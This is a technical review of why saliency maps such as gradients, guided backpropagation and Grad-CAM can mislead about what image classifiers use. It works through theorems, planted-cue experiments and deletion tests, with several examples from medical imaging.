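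$$z_{ij}=\sum_{k}\sum_{l}w_{kl}\,x_{i-k,\,j-l}\qquad\qquad y=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{ij})$$

Each pixel away from the border affects nine responses, because the filter covers it in nine different placements. Raising $x_{ij}$ a little raises $z_{i+k,j+l}$ by $w_{kl}$ times as much. This changes the score only if that response is positive, since the ReLU otherwise outputs zero. Let $a$ be 1 for a positive response (an active unit) and 0 for a negative one. The slope of the score at the pixel is then

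$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k}\sum_{l}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

For a given filter, the slope in this formula depends only on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. The pixel's brightness does not appear in the formula. In a uniform area, all nine units are in the same state, so every pixel there has the same slope. At an edge, some units are active and others are not, so the slopes differ from those of nearby pixels.

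A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Suppose the filter adds three times the left neighbour to the pixel itself and subtracts twice the right neighbour, and the row continues unchanged at both ends:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Response | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
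| Active | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slope | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The slope is 2 in both flat areas, although one is nine times as bright as the other. Only the four pixels around the edge stand out. Another filter would produce different numbers, but the position of the edge comes from the image, so a filter with random weights can mark it just as well as a trained one. When Adebayo and colleagues applied the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation to this kind of network, the maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

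Deeper networks are more complicated. There, each active unit multiplies its filter weight by the slope $R$ that arrives from the layers above:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k}\sum_{l}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,R_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

In the small network, every $R$ is 1 because the score is a plain sum. In a deep network, $R$ varies in size and sign from unit to unit, which can obscure the edges with noise. This may be why the plain gradient changed in the randomization tests. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle might hold for stacked layers, but their derivation does not prove it.

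They also consider a linear model, $y=\sum_i w_ix_i$. Its slope is $w_i$ everywhere on the path from the baseline to the image, so Integrated Gradients gives

$$E_{\text{IG},i}=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 w_i\,dt=(x_i-x'_i)\,w_i$$

Their paper mistakenly has $w_i/2$ instead of $w_i$. The halved values would add up to only half the difference between the two scores, but completeness requires the full difference. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that, with random weights, Integrated Gradients produces a noisy version of the image, much as gradient times input does.

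### How guided backpropagation reconstructs the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation maps look so clear and differ so little between classes. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, which gives each filter's response at each position its own weight for each class. All the weights are random with mean zero. They prove that, with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map for any class is approximately the input image.

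An example with a patch of two pixels and eight filters shows how this happens. The filters are two copies each of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In each pair, one copy has a class weight of 1 and the other has a class weight of −1. If the patch is (1, 0), a bright pixel next to a dark one, only the copies of (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively. The plain gradient adds these four filters, each multiplied by its class weight, and they cancel to (0, 0). Guided backpropagation discards the two with negative class weights, and the remaining two add up to (2, 0), which is the patch at twice its brightness. For another class with the signs of all the weights reversed, guided backpropagation keeps the two filters it discarded before and gets (2, 0) again.

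Random filters behave in the same way on average. They point in all directions equally often, and those that respond positively to a patch $v$ lie on the same side as $v$. Their sideways components cancel, so their average points towards the patch:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\cdot\mathbf{1}[w\cdot v>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights, and $\lVert v\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Guided backpropagation sets the negative class weights to zero, then multiplies this by the average class weight, which is also $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The plain gradient multiplies it by the average of the unmodified class weights, which is zero, so only noise remains.

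The map is the sum of the overlapping patches. Dividing by $\lVert v\rVert$ gives every patch the same overall strength, however faint it was, so Nie and colleagues must assume that all patches have the same $\lVert v\rVert$ to recover the exact image. Without this assumption, the map still shows the image, but its faint areas are too strong.

The number of filters needed is realistic because each filter covers only a few pixels. Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 3×3 filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1 on a colour image. A network without local filters needs far more units. In their experiments, one such network with 70,000 hidden units produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters, even though its input image was smaller.

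The proof does not cover trained networks, whose filters do not point equally in all directions. Trained filters respond to certain patterns, such as edges, and the network discards patches that contain none of them. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the map of a trained network as a partial reconstruction. To explain why the map hardly depends on the class, they compare two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The units' weights have similar histograms, and they conclude that the two units' maps would be almost the same. This inference is weak because two units can have identical histograms and still give their largest weights to different parts of the image.

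Their experiments are more convincing. For each of 10,000 photographs, they made maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation, in both trained and untrained networks. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

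Nie and colleagues conclude that this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decisions, but some of their results suggest a weaker conclusion. In an untrained VGG-16, the map reproduced every fine detail of the image, while in the trained network, much of the background disappeared. The convolutional layers were responsible for this difference, since the map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network when these layers kept their trained weights and the fully connected layers had random ones. A guided backpropagation map may therefore reflect which patterns the filters have learned to detect, but hardly how the upper layers use them to choose a class. This might also explain why Yona and Greenfeld found different maps for trained and untrained networks.

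*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that earlier theories of modified backpropagation methods explain only individual behaviours and lack sufficient guarantees. It proposes a single theory for the whole family of methods.

### What averaging does to a Grad-CAM map

Grad-CAM doesn't discard negative slopes on the way back through the network, so the argument about reconstruction doesn't apply to it. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) point out that Grad-CAM's problem is the averaging step. Grad-CAM multiplies a whole activation map by one channel weight, even if the network uses different parts of that map differently.

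Suppose a network has one activation map with two positions, and the class score is 3a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations at those positions. The gradients of the score with respect to a₁ and a₂ are 3 and −1, and Grad-CAM averages them to get a channel weight of 1.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Slopes | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Class score | 2 | −2 |
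| Grad-CAM | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Slope times response | 3, −1 | 0, −2 |

In the first image, both positions turn equally red, although the second lowers the score. The second image's heatmap is more misleading, because its only red position lowers the score and nothing in the image raises it.

The last row of the table is HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose. It skips the averaging and multiplies each response by its own slope:

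$$H^c=\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

Removing negative values, as is usual, leaves the map of the first image red only at the first position and the map of the second image blank.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The class score is then

$$y^c=b^c+\sum_k\sum_i\sum_j w^c_{kij}A^k_{ij}$$

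The slope at each position is its weight $w^c_{kij}$, so HiResCAM's values before the ReLU are exactly the terms of this sum. Each one is a position's contribution to the score, compared with a response of zero. Grad-CAM's values can have the wrong total as well as the wrong locations. In one channel with slopes $g$ and $Z$ positions, the totals of the two maps differ by

$$\sum_i\sum_j g_{ij}A_{ij}-\bar g\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}=Z\cdot\mathrm{cov}(g,A)$$

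where $\bar g$ is the average slope. In the first image, the covariance is zero because the responses are equal, so Grad-CAM has the right total in the wrong places. In the second, the covariance is −2, and Grad-CAM has a total of 2 instead of −2.

How much this matters depends on how the network ends:

| End of the network | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each activation map, then one fully connected layer (standard ResNets, GoogLeNet, DenseNets) | Exact | Exact, same map |
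| One fully connected layer without averaging | Can be wrong | Exact |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG-16) | No guarantee | No guarantee |

"Exact" here describes the map before the ReLU, up to a constant factor, and only at the last convolutional layer. The first row is the case of constant channel weights described earlier, in which averaging loses no information. It includes the DenseNet121 that Molinski and colleagues used on head CT scans. In the last row, there are more ReLUs between the activation maps and the score, so the slopes describe only small changes, and the products need not add up to the score.

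To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that the networks no longer averaged their activation maps. They trained both on photographs of 20 kinds of object and measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the network used. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet. For HiResCAM it was always 0, because the researchers took the locations used to be the ones that HiResCAM computes. The distances therefore measure only how far apart the two methods' heatmaps were.

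The researchers also asked online workers to compare 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had produced each map. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM map bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map bigger in 14%. Someone who chose between the methods by appearance would probably have picked Grad-CAM, although HiResCAM was provably more faithful for these networks.

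The error can also make a model look worse than it is. Draelos and Carin show maps from a model that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, which are irrelevant, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the model for a mistake it had not made. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

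### A network that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, test an extreme case of the averaging problem. They build networks that cannot use part of the image and check whether Grad-CAM still highlights that part.

Their theorem concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters. A ReLU and a max-pooling step, which keeps the largest response in each small block, reduce each activation map from $h\times w$ to $h'\times w'$ positions. One linear layer then computes the class score. The researchers set all of this layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled maps to zero, so the network is blind to that half. They draw the filter values and the remaining weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If $h'$ is even and $V$ is greater than 20,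 the expected Grad-CAM value at any position satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m_{ij}\rVert$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the patch of the image that the filters cover at that position. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black, and it is the same for the half that the network uses and the half that it does not.

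The proof starts with the channel weight, which Grad-CAM computes by averaging the slopes over the whole map. The slopes are zero in the blind half but random in the upper half, so their average is almost never exactly zero. Grad-CAM then applies this weight everywhere, including the blind half. If any filter responds at a blind position, the weighted sum there is as likely to be positive as negative. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the expected value at that position is above zero.

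This result is an average over many random networks. In a single network, a given blind position turns red only about half the time. The condition that $V$ is greater than 20 comes from an approximation in the proof, but an exact expression earlier in the proof is positive for any number of filters.

The more serious question is which real networks resemble this one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the random weights by citing work in which networks stay close to their starting weights during training under certain conditions. They defend the single linear layer by noting that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But a standard ResNet averages each activation map before its linear layer, which gives every position in a channel the same weight. Such a network cannot use only half of its last activation map, so the theorem does not apply to it.

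The researchers also trained a more realistic network on ImageNet. They removed the last max-pooling step from VGG-16, which left activation maps of 14×14 cells, and fixed the first fully connected layer's weights for the lowest nine rows of cells at zero. Each cell responds to a large area of the image, so some pixels below the remaining five rows can still affect the score. The researchers traced these influences back through the layers and found that the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the score. The network still chose the correct class for 66.5% of the validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for a version without the restriction.

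They tested the heatmaps on two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind part. For the first set, called STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For the second, STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal on top of another. They then divided the strength of the heatmap in the blind part by its strength in the whole image. With $\Lambda$ for the enlarged map, the measure is

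$$\mu(\Lambda)=\frac{\lVert\Lambda_{\text{blind}}\rVert}{\lVert\Lambda\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is again the square root of the sum of squares. A correct map scores 0, and a map with the same value everywhere would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 0.49. The table shows the averages and standard deviations, multiplied by 100:

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
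| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

A map with a value of 1 throughout the visible part and about 0.41 throughout the blind part would give Grad-CAM's figure of 22.7. A viewer who saw colour on both animals would naturally assume the network had used both.

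Better channel weights do not solve the problem. Ablation-CAM weights each activation map by how far the score falls when that map is removed, and Score-CAM measures its weights by changing the input. Both did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, because they still apply one weight to a whole map. Eigen-CAM, which uses the dominant pattern in the activation maps and ignores the class score, did worse than a uniform map.

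HiResCAM correctly left the blind part of the image blank, even though this network has several fully connected layers, because the slopes at the masked positions are zero and so the products are zero too. But its maps were blank over the lowest 61% of the image, and the network was blind to only 24%. The remaining 37% could influence the prediction through neighbouring cells, yet HiResCAM could never mark it. The guarantee that Draelos and Carin prove therefore applies to positions in the last activation map, but not to the pixels that appear underneath when software lays the enlarged map over the image.

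The experiment shows that a trained, fairly accurate network can have maps with this fault, but not how large the fault is in ordinary networks, where nobody has set the weights to zero. The fault probably grows with the differences between the slopes within a channel, which developers can measure directly.

### Identical predictions with different maps

The faults described so far arise in the step from the class score to the heatmap. Srinivas and Fleuret found a problem with the class score itself, which they described in 2021 in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Networks that choose between several classes usually convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

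$$p_c=\frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}}$$

Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every class score. The probabilities are then

$$\frac{e^{y^c+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{y^j+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{y^c}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{y^j}}=p_c$$

Every probability stays the same for every possible image. The gradient of each class score, however, changes by the gradient of $g$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\big(y^c+g(x)\big)=\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i}+\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}$$

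Because $g$ can be any function, it can change the map in any way. If $g(x)=\sum_i m_ix_i$, the slope for each pixel $i$ increases by $m_i$, and the values $m_i$ could form a drawing of a lung. If they are large enough, the gradient map for every class will show that drawing, even though the network's predictions are unchanged.

For example, suppose a pixel has a slope of 0.2 for "pneumonia" and −0.1 for "healthy". Adding $5x_i$ to both scores changes the slopes to 5.2 and 4.9. The pixel now seems to be strong evidence for both classes, but the difference between its slopes is still 0.3, and the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores.

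The same argument applies to other methods that start from a class score. With this choice of $g$, Integrated Gradients changes by $m_i(x_i-x'_i)$ at each pixel. Grad-CAM changes if $g$ depends on the last activation maps, because the channel weights then include the slopes of $g$. The earlier example made this kind of change by adding 10 to all the weights of the three-patient network.

Explaining the difference between two class scores, as in the three-patient example, avoids the problem. So does explaining the logarithm of the probability, whose slope is

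$$\frac{\partial\log p_c}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i}-\sum_j p_j\frac{\partial y^j}{\partial x_i}$$

The slope of $g$ appears in both terms and cancels because the probabilities add up to 1. The problem does not arise in networks that compute a single score for a disease and convert it with $1/(1+e^{-y})$, because each probability then corresponds to exactly one score.

The argument proves that a network's predictions do not determine its gradient maps. It doesn't prove that ordinary training adds a misleading function to the scores, and the gradients of ordinary networks often look related to the object in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that they look this way because the class scores also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. The gradients became more structured when they trained networks to make this model fit real images better,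 and less structured when they trained them to make it fit worse. If they are right, a bright area in a gradient map may mark something typical of pneumonia X-rays even if it doesn't distinguish them from healthy ones.

### The impossibility theorem

In 2024, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues published *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* in PNAS. Their main result concerns methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness means, as before, that the importances add up to the difference between the score and a baseline. Linearity, as Wang and colleagues define it, means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its importances are the same weighted sum of theirs. Wang and colleagues warn that such properties may not be enough to make an explanation useful, even though they sound desirable.

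Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone can use the importances to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near one input. For instance, a doctor might want to know whether a slightly higher blood pressure reading would raise or lower this patient's risk score. Any rule for answering from the importances has a sensitivity, the chance that it recognises the first claim when it is true, and a specificity, the chance that it rejects the claim when it is false. The theorem is that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, then in the worst case

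$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives a sum of exactly 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The richness condition is mild, and neural networks meet it because the functions they compute can bend sharply between the baseline and the patient's value.

Suppose two models each use a single feature, whose value is 0 at the baseline and 2 for the patient. The first model's score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's value. The second model's score rises from 0 to 2 over the first half of that range, then falls back to 1 over the second half. Completeness requires the feature's importance to be 1 in both models, because both scores are 1 higher at the patient's value than at the baseline. But a slightly higher reading would raise the first model's score and lower the second's. The importance alone is not enough to tell the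 models apart. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend this kind of argument to models with many features.

A complete attribution can still be correct under the theorem. An importance of 1 correctly measures how much the feature accounts for the difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to use it to predict what a small change would do. The theorem describes the worst case over all models in the class and doesn't indicate how often importances mislead in the models people train. A particular model may change steadily enough for its importances to predict small changes well, but someone would have to check this by other means. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, much as Babic and colleagues suggest for individual patients.

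The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, which lacks completeness. Grad-CAM comes closest in a network that averages its activation maps, where the heatmap's values before the ReLU add up to the score minus the bias. Even then, the theorem does not apply, because only a linear layer lies between the activation maps and the score, and the theorem requires a kind of nonlinearity that a linear layer lacks.

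Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem, but this doesn't help a doctor reading an X-ray. The complicated part of the network lies between the pixels and the last activation maps, and Grad-CAM provides no information about it. If a patch of lung is red, the activation maps at that position counted, at least approximately, in favour of pneumonia. The doctor still cannot tell whether a slightly denser shadow in the patch would raise or lower the score.

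## Experiments that plant a cue or remove part of the image

The proofs apply only to networks that meet their assumptions. To find out how well heatmaps work on other trained networks, researchers run two kinds of experiment. In one, they plant a cue in the training images, such as a hospital's tag on every X-ray of one class, so that the model learns to rely on it, and then check whether the heatmap marks the cue. In the other, they delete or restore the parts of an image that the heatmap highlights and measure how a trained model's prediction changes.

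Researchers who plant a cue know in advance what a correct heatmap should show, much as Taimeskhanov and colleagues knew which part of the image their network could not use. However, this method requires training a special model. Deleting parts of an image works on any model, including one already in use at a hospital, but the result depends on what replaces the deleted parts.

### Making sure that the model uses the cue

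A model may ignore a planted cue. In an example from *AttributionLab* (2023), a network classified all its training images correctly using only the informative objects near the edge and ignoring those in the centre. A heatmap with a blank centre would have been correct, but a researcher who assumed the network used all the objects would have marked it wrong.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure how much a model relies on the cue. They take images that the model does not assign to class $j$, add the cue that went with class $j$ in training, and count how often the prediction changes to $j$:

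$$\text{reliance}=P\big(\text{prediction with cue}=j\;\big|\;\text{prediction without cue}\neq j\big)$$

They treat a model as relying on the cue if this proportion is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every cue and class.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, make the cue necessary for high accuracy. They take photographs of two bird species and keep each label with probability $r$, switching it otherwise. They then choose one of the two labels and add the cue to every image that now has it. A model that used only the birds would have an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$ that is 50%, so a model that reaches 95% must be using the cue.

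### Hand X-rays with a hospital tag

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty. For some networks, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the training X-rays of children before puberty. For others, they added a pair of vertical stripes or blurred the background. They ran the same experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They tested four saliency methods, but not Grad-CAM.

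An ideal map for a model that relies on the tag would highlight the tag and nothing else. The researchers measured the SSIM between this ideal and the actual maps, both for models that relied on the tag and for normal models that had never learned it. These are their results for the hand X-rays:

| Method | Similarity to ideal, model uses tag | Similarity to ideal, model ignores tag | Similarity to ideal, model uses blur |
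|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model did not. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps were slightly closer to the ideal for models that ignored the tag (0.76) than for models that relied on it (0.71). So a bright tag in a heatmap is a reason to test the model, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

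Guided backpropagation had the highest similarity in both cases, probably because it tends to reproduce sharp edges such as those of a tag. SSIM scores are also inflated for all four methods because the ideal map is almost entirely black, so the difference between the two tag columns is more informative than either column alone.

None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. The exact size of this failure is uncertain, since another table in the paper's appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for models trained on blurred X-rays. The ideal map is also debatable, because it covers the whole background, while a model might detect blur from a few places where an edge would normally be sharp. Still, real cues can be just as hard to see. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which need not leave a mark in any one place on the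 image.

### When nobody suspects the cue

A developer who already suspects that the model relies on the tag hardly needs a heatmap. She can paste the tag onto other X-rays and see whether the predictions change, which is how the researchers measured reliance. A heatmap would be more useful if it revealed cues that nobody had thought of.

If the developer looks at an X-ray with the tag, she may notice that the map colors the tag red, provided that she requested the map for the class that goes with the tag. If none of her X-rays has the tag, the map would have to look wrong in some other way for her to detect that the model relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by taking X-rays without the tag and comparing the maps of models that relied on the tag with those of normal models. The similarity between the maps (SSIM) was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for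 the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a cue the developer doesn't already know about.

This conclusion is probably right, but the numbers alone do not establish it. By the researchers' rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But two normal models trained from different random weights may also produce different maps, and a developer would have reason to suspect a model only if its maps differed by more than that. Developers also usually have only one model, so they have nothing to compare it with.

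The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants saw predictions from dog-breed models, with or without an explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. Only some of them were told to look out for irrelevant cues. For models that relied on such a cue, the median ratings were:

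| Explanation | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious, with a median rating of 3 instead of 4, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Only the participants who had concept scores and knew about the cues rejected the faulty models. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "has a tag", so it can expose a tag only if someone thinks to test for one.

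Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that heatmaps may contain evidence, invisible to people, that a model relies on a cue. Using simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 models that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier to identify which kind of model had produced a given heatmap, and tested it on heatmaps from new models. Its accuracy was 80% when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. For pictures that lacked the cue but belonged to the class associated with it, accuracy was 84% to 90%.

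This is good evidence that the maps differ systematically, even when the cue is absent. But the classifier had learned from heatmaps of 70 models with the same cue and 70 without it, and a developer who does not know what cue to look for cannot build such a training set. The experiment therefore does not show that anyone can use these differences to find an unknown cue.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures in the 2022 study. They compared heatmaps of pure noise with the ideal maps and got an SSIM of 0.965, almost as high as for perfect heatmaps. This is a good reason to be cautious about raw SSIM values, but the number is odd, because Adebayo and colleagues put the SSIM of two random images below 0.00023. The two groups may have scaled their maps differently or used different constants in the formula.

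### How much of the map falls on the cue

Zhou and colleagues replaced SSIM with a simpler measure, the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the region $F$ where the cue can appear:

$$\text{share}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$. If only the cue predicts the label, the share should be close to 100%. If a map spread importance at random, the share would equal the fraction of the image that the region covers.

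In one experiment, researchers trained 100 networks, each on one pair of similar species and one planted cue: a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise or a watermark. They analysed the 70% of networks with an accuracy above 95%, using the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None of these methods consistently placed close to 100% of the importance inside the altered region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. The average pixel inside the region therefore got about three times as much importance as one outside it, although the pixels outside were almost useless for predicting the label.

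The network was a standard ResNet-34, for which Grad-CAM is exact at the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM's errors in this experiment probably have other sources. For images of this size, the last activation maps have only 7×7 cells, so the enlarged heatmap extends past the edges of a narrow stripe. A cell's activation can also depend on pixels some distance away.

The methods often had more trouble identifying the absence of a watermark than its presence. If every photograph of one kind has a watermark and no photograph of the other kind does, a missing watermark is a good reason to predict the second kind, so Zhou and colleagues counted importance in the watermark's region as correct for both kinds. They warn that people may misunderstand the reason for a negative prediction. This is often a problem with a healthy person's X-ray, because the result is based on the absence of anything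 abnormal.

In further experiments, the share did not rise reliably as networks became more accurate during training and so more dependent on the cue. Making the cue more visible did not raise the share consistently either, except for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP is therefore least useful for faint watermarks, which people are most likely to miss.

Real models often combine an irrelevant cue with real evidence. To study this, the researchers increased $r$ so that the birds also predicted the label. Let $a$ be the accuracy possible from the birds alone, and suppose that the model is always right when it can use the cue. SHAP rests on Shapley values, which average how much a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes last. With 50% as the accuracy of guessing, the cue's value is $\tfrac12[(1-0.5)+(1-a)]$ and the birds' value is $\tfrac12[(a-0.5)+0]$. The cue's share of the total is

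$$\frac{1.5-a}{(1.5-a)+(a-0.5)}=1.5-a\;\ge\;1.5-r$$

With $r=0.8$, at least 70% of the importance should fall on the cue. Only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear decline in the cue's share as $r$ rose. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range for watermarks, but only on images that contained a watermark.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that before interpreting a real model, developers train a similar one that has to use a known feature and check that their saliency method highlights it. This would be sensible for a hospital that worries about tags on its X-rays. However, passing the trial with a visible tag would not show that the method can find a difference between scanners.

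### Deleting and restoring parts of an image

A deletion test removes the parts of an image in the order in which the heatmap ranks them, starting with the most important, and records the model's probability for a class after each step. If the map is right about what the model used, the probability should fall quickly. With $p(q)$ for the probability after removing the top fraction $q$ of the image, the score is the area under the curve:

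$$\text{deletion score}=\int_0^1 p(q)\,dq$$

A deletion test removes parts of the image in order, from most to least important according to the heatmap, and a lower score is better. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the parts in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly and a higher score is better.

Suppose an image has four patches, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 for cancer when the third patch is present and 0.1 when it is missing. A map that ranks this patch first gets a deletion score of 0.2, and a map that ranks it last gets 0.8. Random rankings average 0.5. The insertion scores are 0.8 for the first map and 0.2 for the second.

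### Grad-CAM on breast MRI scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used these tests to compare seven saliency methods on a model that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The model is a vision transformer, like TANGERINE. They tested it on 116 scans, removing 5% of the patches at a time.

The results depended greatly on how they removed a patch. They could paint it black or white, fill it with the scan's lowest intensity, or use attention masking, which makes the transformer leave the patch out of its calculations. The table compares Grad-CAM's deletion scores with those of a random order:

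| What happens to a deleted patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| Painted white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Filled with lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Left out by attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

With attention masking, Grad-CAM was clearly better than a random order. The 95% confidence interval for its average score was 0.314 to 0.358, compared with 0.479 to 0.546 for the random order (lower is better). Grad-CAM also did better on the insertion test, where it scored 0.637 and the random order scored 0.505. The patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest therefore affected this model's predictions more than other patches did, on average.

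With black patches, Grad-CAM's advantage over the random order almost vanished, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed, but the random order's score fell from 0.512 to 0.355. The black was ten standard deviations below average, far darker than anything in the scans, so a few black patches probably disrupted the model wherever they were. All the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, slightly above the roughly one third that a three-class model would average if its output no longer depended on the scan. If the researchers had used only black patches, they might have concluded that Grad-CAM was useless for this model.

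Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over the three classes, for a fair comparison with attention maps that do not depend on a class. For the averaged maps, they replaced the ReLU with absolute gradients, so evidence for and against a class could no longer cancel. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and its confidence interval now overlapped with that of the random order. This suggests that Grad-CAM's advantage came mostly from information about a particular class, not from finding parts of the scan that matter for every class, but either change could have worsened the score. For Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by gradients, the same two changes made almost no difference (0.412 before and 0.403 after).

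HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in the deletion test with attention masking, scoring 0.417. This does not contradict Draelos and Carin's proof, which does not cover transformers, but it means their advice to replace Grad-CAM may not apply to newer medical models.

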